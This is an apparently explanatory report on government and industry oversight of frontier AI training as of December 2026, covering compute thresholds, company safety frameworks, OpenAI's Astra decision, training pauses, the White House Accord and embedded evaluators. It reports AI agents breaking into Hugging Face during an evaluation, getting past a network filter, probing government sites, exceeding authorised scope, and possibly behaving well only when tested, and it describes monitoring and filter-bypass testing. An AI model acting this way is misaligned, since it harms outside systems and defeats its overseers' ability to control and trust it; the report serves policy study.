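# Government oversight and industry self-regulation of frontier AI training, and why regulation is often assumed to be politically unlikely

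## What frontier training is and who could oversee it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies train such models, most of them in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training gives a model its abilities, including dangerous ones, and the companies mostly decide for themselves what to test for, what would make them stop, and how much to tell outsiders. Proposals to give some of these decisions to a public authority go back years. There is also a long-standing assumption that no such proposal will pass, at least in Washington and at least until something goes badly wrong.

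To judge whether regulation is politically unlikely, readers need some idea of what there is to oversee. "Regulating AI" can mean checking a product before customers get it, or having a say in what happens inside a company months earlier. The second requires quite different powers and much more information.

### The life of a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the process that sets them. It begins with pre-training, in which the model works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, software adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This can go on for months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips. A cloud provider or a power company can tell that something big is running, but only the developer's staff can follow what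 the model is learning, and in practice the company's management decides whether to stop. Companies guard even the existence of a run. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list as one risk of disclosure that details of computing use could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program or working through a task on a simulated computer, and an automatic scorer grades each attempt. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The important change for oversight is that the model now acts, often using software tools over many steps, whereas in pre-training it only predicted text. Engineers monitor the scores and read samples, but there are far too many attempts for people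 to read them all, and other models do some of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. As in pre-training, outsiders can see almost none of this.

Testing overlaps with both stages and continues after them. Staff look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and try to get around the model's safeguards. Companies sometimes invite outsiders to take part in this testing. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have given British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers (filters that catch harmful requests). The testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

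The American testers work for a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the office had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. Private evaluation firms depend on the goodwill of the companies, which can limit their access or drop them.

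In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a voluntary channel through which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before passing it to "other trusted partners". Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of the development or release of new models. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identified as a gap that a major developer can decline to take part. The White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

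Internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using the model, follows testing but often begins well before testing ends. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) restricts the term to systems that only the developing organisation can use. Charnock and colleagues prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work, such as AI research or producing training data, whether or not customers can use it too. The wider definition seems better for thinking about oversight, since a company can sell a model while also using it to help train its successor. Internal deployment can also overlap with development. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of that model's development.

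Models in internal use often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request, and internal systems that can change experimental code or launch training runs. Regulators can learn about a public model from user complaints, press coverage and rivals' tests. Internal use produces none of these, so they learn only what the company chooses or is legally required to report. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit protocols before testing begins. AI companies do sometimes let outsiders in. Anthropic allowed David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems, and he found several new vulnerabilities.

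Release is the stage everyone can see, and a government has shown that it can stop a model there. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic disabled both in response. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, after the company pledged to address the security risks, as Ghaffary and Eastland recount in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. These interventions were strong, though lawyers dispute their legal basis, and they restricted access to models the companies had already trained.

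### Counting compute

A government that wants rules for frontier training has to say which training runs it means, preferably before they start. Legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the work per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Many current models send each token through only part of the network, so the parameters that matter are the active ones, those that a given token actually passes through. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens the sum is

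6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is almost exactly the level at which California's frontier law begins to apply, and ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A compute threshold is attractive because a company knows the number of chips and the length of the run before training starts, and an outsider who knows both can roughly check the total.

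Training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, partly because of reinforcement learning. The formula suits pre-training, where the model learns from every token it reads. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the gain depends heavily on the tasks and the quality of the scoring. If the model in the example generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, that adds about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the original total, before counting the updates to the parameters. A careful regulator could include this compute (California's law counts later training as well as the original run). But the total would be the same whether the extra compute slightly improved the model's prose or gave it a new ability to break into networks.

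Efficiency gains also make training compute a weaker measure of ability. Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If they halve it, a developer can match the model in the example with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. Training a small model on the outputs of a large one has a similar effect. A model can also use more compute after training, by working on a problem for longer or making many attempts at it. Charnock and colleagues note that this can raise effective capability far beyond what training compute would suggest, and they want companies to report how much of this compute goes to their internal models.

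The alternatives to using compute also have problems. Executive Order 14409 identifies "covered frontier models" by a classified test of their cyber abilities, which is closer to what people worry about, but the test requires a model that already exists. A government can use compute to decide where to look while a training run is still being planned, but probably not for much more than that.

### Why overseeing training differs from overseeing release

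Product law usually starts to apply when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper think that frontier AI rules have inherited this approach, along with the assumptions that development is over before deployment starts and that the risk comes from outside users. The approach works well for a toaster, but an AI model can create risks before its release. A model with tools can reach other people's computers while it is still being trained or tested, and someone can steal its parameters as soon as they exist. Charnock and colleagues also cite earlier work on the risk that a model used inside the company, if misaligned or compromised by an attacker, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the next model's training data.

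A bill from the summer of 2026 shows how easily a drafter can leave out the kind of incident that oversight should cover. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). As Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Read literally, the bill would seem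 not to cover it.

Oversight of training would close that gap, but it would be difficult. Staff can retrain an internal model, connect it to other systems and change its permissions at any time, so a certificate may describe little of what is running a month later. An inspector would also need to see material that the company hides from rivals and thieves. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure could expose proprietary methods or help an adversary (or a misaligned model) to evade safeguards. They propose publishing summaries and sharing the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted auditors. But a government office that holds details about frontier models is itself a target, a risk that the Congressional Research Service raises even about the voluntary scheme. Release rules are easier to write and enforce, and most people encounter a model only after release, but these rules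 come too late to prevent harms that happen before then.

### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

Oversight arrangements range from self-regulation to full government oversight. Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules, individually or jointly, and those rules have no legal force. In co-regulation, the law sets the duty, while private bodies write the standards or check compliance. Full government oversight places legal duties on developers that a public body can itself check and enforce.

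| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies | The companies, or auditors they choose | Managers and boards |
| Co-regulation | Lawmakers set the duty; private bodies often write the detail | Often private auditors | A public body or the courts |
| Government oversight | Lawmakers and a regulator | The regulator's own staff | The regulator or the courts |

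A system of oversight that includes outside auditors can still be self-regulation. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls during training, third-party auditors and a review committee of each company's board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), so it remains self-regulation.

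Bills before Congress illustrate the other two rows. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, a new regulator would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private auditors, to examine the models. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal and external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California's SB 53 is harder to classify but is probably closest to co-regulation. It puts legal duties on developers, including summarizing the risks from internal use, but leaves much of the content of the safety rules to each company, and Kwon and Casper found no independent verification in it.

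The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic fits none of the rows very well. The government took enforcement action without first publishing a safety standard for the company to meet. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that no specific statute confines this power, and that agreements aren't really voluntary if officials can threaten companies that refuse to cooperate. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system. People who want more oversight of training can share the complaint, because this kind of pressure can hold back a release but doesn't set a standard for the next training run.

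### The position in December 2026

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier training in the United States. In October, the law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) described the lack of any comprehensive federal law on AI development or deployment. On December 4, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that bills and drafts were circulating, but that there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. Some binding rules do exist. California's law is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied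 since August 2025. Company policy governs the rest, including, in the United States, decisions to start, continue or stop a training run.

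## How AI companies set and apply their own limits on training

AI companies set their own limits on training in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

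All three involve roughly the same steps. The company names a danger, sets a level of ability at which the danger becomes serious, tests its models against that level, adds safeguards, decides whether to go on, and reports what it did. Nearly every step depends on someone's judgment, usually that of a company employee.

### From a named danger to a safeguard

The companies' lists of dangers partly overlap. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned models that people rely on heavily, and automated research. Anthropic's table has no separate row for cyberattacks, although the danger of them led to OpenAI's most far-reaching decision of the year.

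A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is devising a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carrying it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

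Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress happening in one, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold, so a year at double speed would bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth.

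In July, Anthropic had to refine even this definition. It considered a case in which AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That is a defensible reading, but it means a model could do a large share of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold.

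Testing has become less rigid too. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company missed one deadline by three days, and the second version extended the interval to six months. That version also replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the current version, Anthropic doesn't try to specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. There are decent reasons for this, since tests go out of date quickly and a fixed test can miss a new risk. But it gives outsiders less basis for arguing that a model should have failed.

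In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* limits training itself only at the Critical level. At the High level, OpenAI may not deploy a model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

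Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against weapons misuse, which include filters, access controls and rewards for people who find ways past the filters. For automated research, it plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added "tracked" levels in certain domains. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

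### Who decides, and who finds out

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision and can therefore overrule the group.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve first.

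An internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, praises the stricter security standard in the April version but calls the governance section thin and external accountability limited. None of the three companies gives an outsider a veto over a training run, unless one counts Anthropic's trust.

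Outsiders learn how companies apply their limits mostly through reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that it thinks poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. It must get an external review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise it must get one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgments were sound.

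Anthropic's employees may be a better check than either review. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. Anthropic now sends it to fewer people because some of the material was too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company.

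### The Astra decision

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. The company was already worried when it tested the model because OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, though Astra was not involved. On the night of August 6, after several days of evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day.

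OpenAI could act before it had finished collecting evidence because it used "cannot rule out" as its threshold, which is a lower bar than "has reached". It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, while work that met them could continue. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

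OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes how the company monitors its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools.

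A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused at that point, and OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra. It restarted that run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical.

The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions with human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

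OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and planted tempting security targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's leadership judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the release began on September 3. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that for everyone else, the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

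The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did here. The company stopped work, used a lot of computing power on monitoring and accepted delays to a flagship product. But the framework contains no figure an outsider could use to judge whether 91.5% was enough, and the further filters behind the refusals make the question harder still. The blog ailabwatch had made this complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when the current version came out. The framework's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, so in the blog's view it "isn't much of a commitment".

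A perfect score on the planted targets should also be read with care, because a model may behave well when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own assessments. And the large training run had restarted before the public saw the full evidence, under requirements that OpenAI wrote itself and judged itself to have met.

### The other pauses of 2026

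Astra was one of several cases in which a company stopped or delayed something:

| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | The Hugging Face break-in | Some model use in research clusters; reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks for the training; the largest planned run waited until August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Security concerns after its models breached outside organisations in tests | External cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the environments |
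| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past a network filter | Other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Precaution, according to Anthropic | General release of new advanced models; pre-training of the next model | Pre-training moved from November to January |

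Anthropic announced its summer measures on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts differ on what triggered OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that got past the filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model yet, so the good test results apparently didn't carry over to the next version.

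The most recent example is Anthropic's November pause in releasing advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company would use six extra weeks to move technical staff to safety and security and set up systems to better protect its models from theft. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the delays as costly. They came less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut, when it had new shareholders to satisfy. Anthropic also activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy around the time of the debut, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

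Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level once AI is improving itself. The waiting periods would then total 84 days. Amodei reasonably presents the measure as an experiment and a first small step, but 84 days would not give people much time to catch a problem and fix it.

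Outsiders can check whether a company has released a new model much more easily than whether it has stopped a particular kind of training. A company can pause one training run and continue others, as OpenAI did in August when it kept up smaller-scale training. Both companies have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, but so far the public knows about the training pauses mainly because the companies announced them.

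The frameworks required little of this. OpenAI's Critical level accounts for the limits on Astra, but the two-week training pause followed an incident, and OpenAI described its response as going beyond the current framework. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay only in narrow circumstances. In an April revision, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, and it seems to have used that freedom in November. That decision reflects well on the managers who made it, but it is weaker evidence of what other managers would do under the same policy.

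### How the limits move

Companies can easily change their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions for updating the policy at twelve companies, but conditions for halting development plans at only eight. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Others loosened it, such as the decision in May 2025 that one of its security standards need not protect against sophisticated insiders.

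The biggest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had summarised the policy in those terms. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company declined to commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

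If a model crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and delay if necessary. Neither promise covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is probably the situation people worry about most. In that case Anthropic has no duty to stop, though it must explain its reasoning and may need approval from the board and the trust.

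Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. It also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal consensus on regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, so the failure to pass binding rules became one of its arguments for weakening its voluntary commitments.

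Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He credited the company with admitting this openly, but thought that breaking them would make future trust harder, both between laboratories and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change at Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake in the first place.

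Karnofsky's side has a point that an unconditional promise to stop could leave the frontier to less careful companies. But Anthropic says it wants the industry to move together, and rivals have less reason to hold back if Anthropic can withdraw its own promise once it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz seems about right to call the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

Anthropic's new policy introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* pointed out that Anthropic expressly does not treat these goals as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past Anthropic's filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, based on a comparison it carried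 out itself.

OpenAI had already announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Google DeepMind thinks its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. All three companies thus treat some of their safety measures, or the value of those measures, as dependent on what other companies do.

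In August, OpenAI promised another rewrite of its framework, to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the existing version was out of date. That may be right, but revising the rules is also a reasonable response to a serious incident. It is awkward, though, that OpenAI was revising the framework during the same weeks it was applying it to Astra.

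### Safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's August Risk Report has a similar structure. To argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, Anthropic claims, among other things, that they probably lack strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. A critic can challenge one of these claims without disputing the whole report.

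A safety case for a training run is harder to write than one for a release, because the model doesn't exist yet. Tests of earlier models help, but Anthropic acknowledges in its report that abilities and tendencies can change suddenly with scale. The case would have to rely more on containment, including what the model can reach during training, who or what is watching it, and what would make the staff stop the run. OpenAI's August controls are the kind of evidence it could use. The developer would probably also have to renew the case during the run, since an argument that was sound in the first week might fail after a month of reinforcement learning.

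Someone also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties eventually judge the arguments, possibly under national regulation. If OpenAI wrote and approved its own safety case, its reasoning would be easier to criticise, but OpenAI would still decide whether to start the run.

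## Joint pledges by companies and governments, and whether they are kept

AI companies also make safety promises jointly, usually at a government's invitation. Officials and company staff agree on a short text, executives sign it, and each company decides how to comply. Any company can refuse to sign, so the text must be acceptable to all of them. Usually nobody is responsible for checking whether the companies comply. A company that breaks its promise risks bad press and worse relations with officials, but not a fine.

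A pledge can have some indirect legal force. American law forbids companies to deceive customers or mislead investors, so a company that claimed to be keeping a pledge while breaking it could face legal action. But someone would have to identify a specific false statement, and pledges are rarely specific enough to make that easy.

| | Who signed | Main promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
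| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Test models before release, protect their parameters, report on their abilities | The companies | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; don't develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed its limits | The companies | Reputation |
| Testing agreements with CAISI (now CAISSI) | Individual developers, starting with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 | Give government testers access before and after release | Government testers, within the access they get | Strained relations with the government |
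| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | An outside evaluator and a board committee | Reputation |

The White House said in 2023 that the commitments it had negotiated with companies would remain in effect until similar regulation came into force, as the Sun Journal reported. Congress has passed no such regulation, so the commitments presumably still apply. But the administration that negotiated them has left office, and President Trump revoked its executive order on AI on his first day back, as PPC Land reports. It isn't clear who in Washington would now ask companies whether they are keeping their commitments.

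The Seoul commitments go furthest on paper, because they cover whether to develop a model at all. The companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level, though, and can change it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a unilateral halt seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, but no body exists to rule on the matter.

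### The White House Accord

The accord is a single page plus signatures. Its full title, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, is "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". Trump signed it with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

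Suppose an agent in training gets past a network filter, as one did at OpenAI in September. The accord's first layer is the company's internal controls, which should detect this because they are meant to cover attempts to hack or enter systems in unintended ways, as well as cyber, biological and chemical risks. The second is an internal team that checks whether the detection worked and makes sure someone fixes the fault. The third is an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems. None of the four layers requires the company to stop the training run during this process.

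The accord also has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, and it doesn't set technical standards for what an auditor must test. The article still calls the external audit the most interesting part, because the idea is familiar from banking and other regulated industries. That seems partly right, but a financial auditor works to published accounting standards and can be sued for negligence. The AI companies have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, and have agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards.

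The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in laws or regulations, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. People who welcomed the accord disagreed about what should come next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

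For two months, the public had no deadlines by which to judge the signatories. On December 3, their representatives met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates. The White House released the dates, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. The dates apply to all six signatories. SpaceX attended the meeting in place of xAI, which it now owns.

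These deadlines make the accord easier to check. If Meta or Nvidia has no auditor on January 1, it will have missed a date it agreed to. The government will also soon have a chance to reconsider the arrangement. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body Trump announced on October 4, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around the start of February, just after the last of the companies' deadlines.

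### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both link the accord's third layer to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and see much of what its staff see. Shortly before the accord, on September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same that day.

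Testing a finished model would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in. It also misses risks that depend on the company as much as on the model, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, gives the example of whether a company's monitoring covers every internal use. A tester who has only the model can't find this out.

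Amodei compares the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is useful for conveying the kind of access he has in mind, but AI evaluators lack the legal powers that back bank supervisors and have only the access the company has agreed to.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that the access had begun. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

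These terms followed some hard bargaining. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

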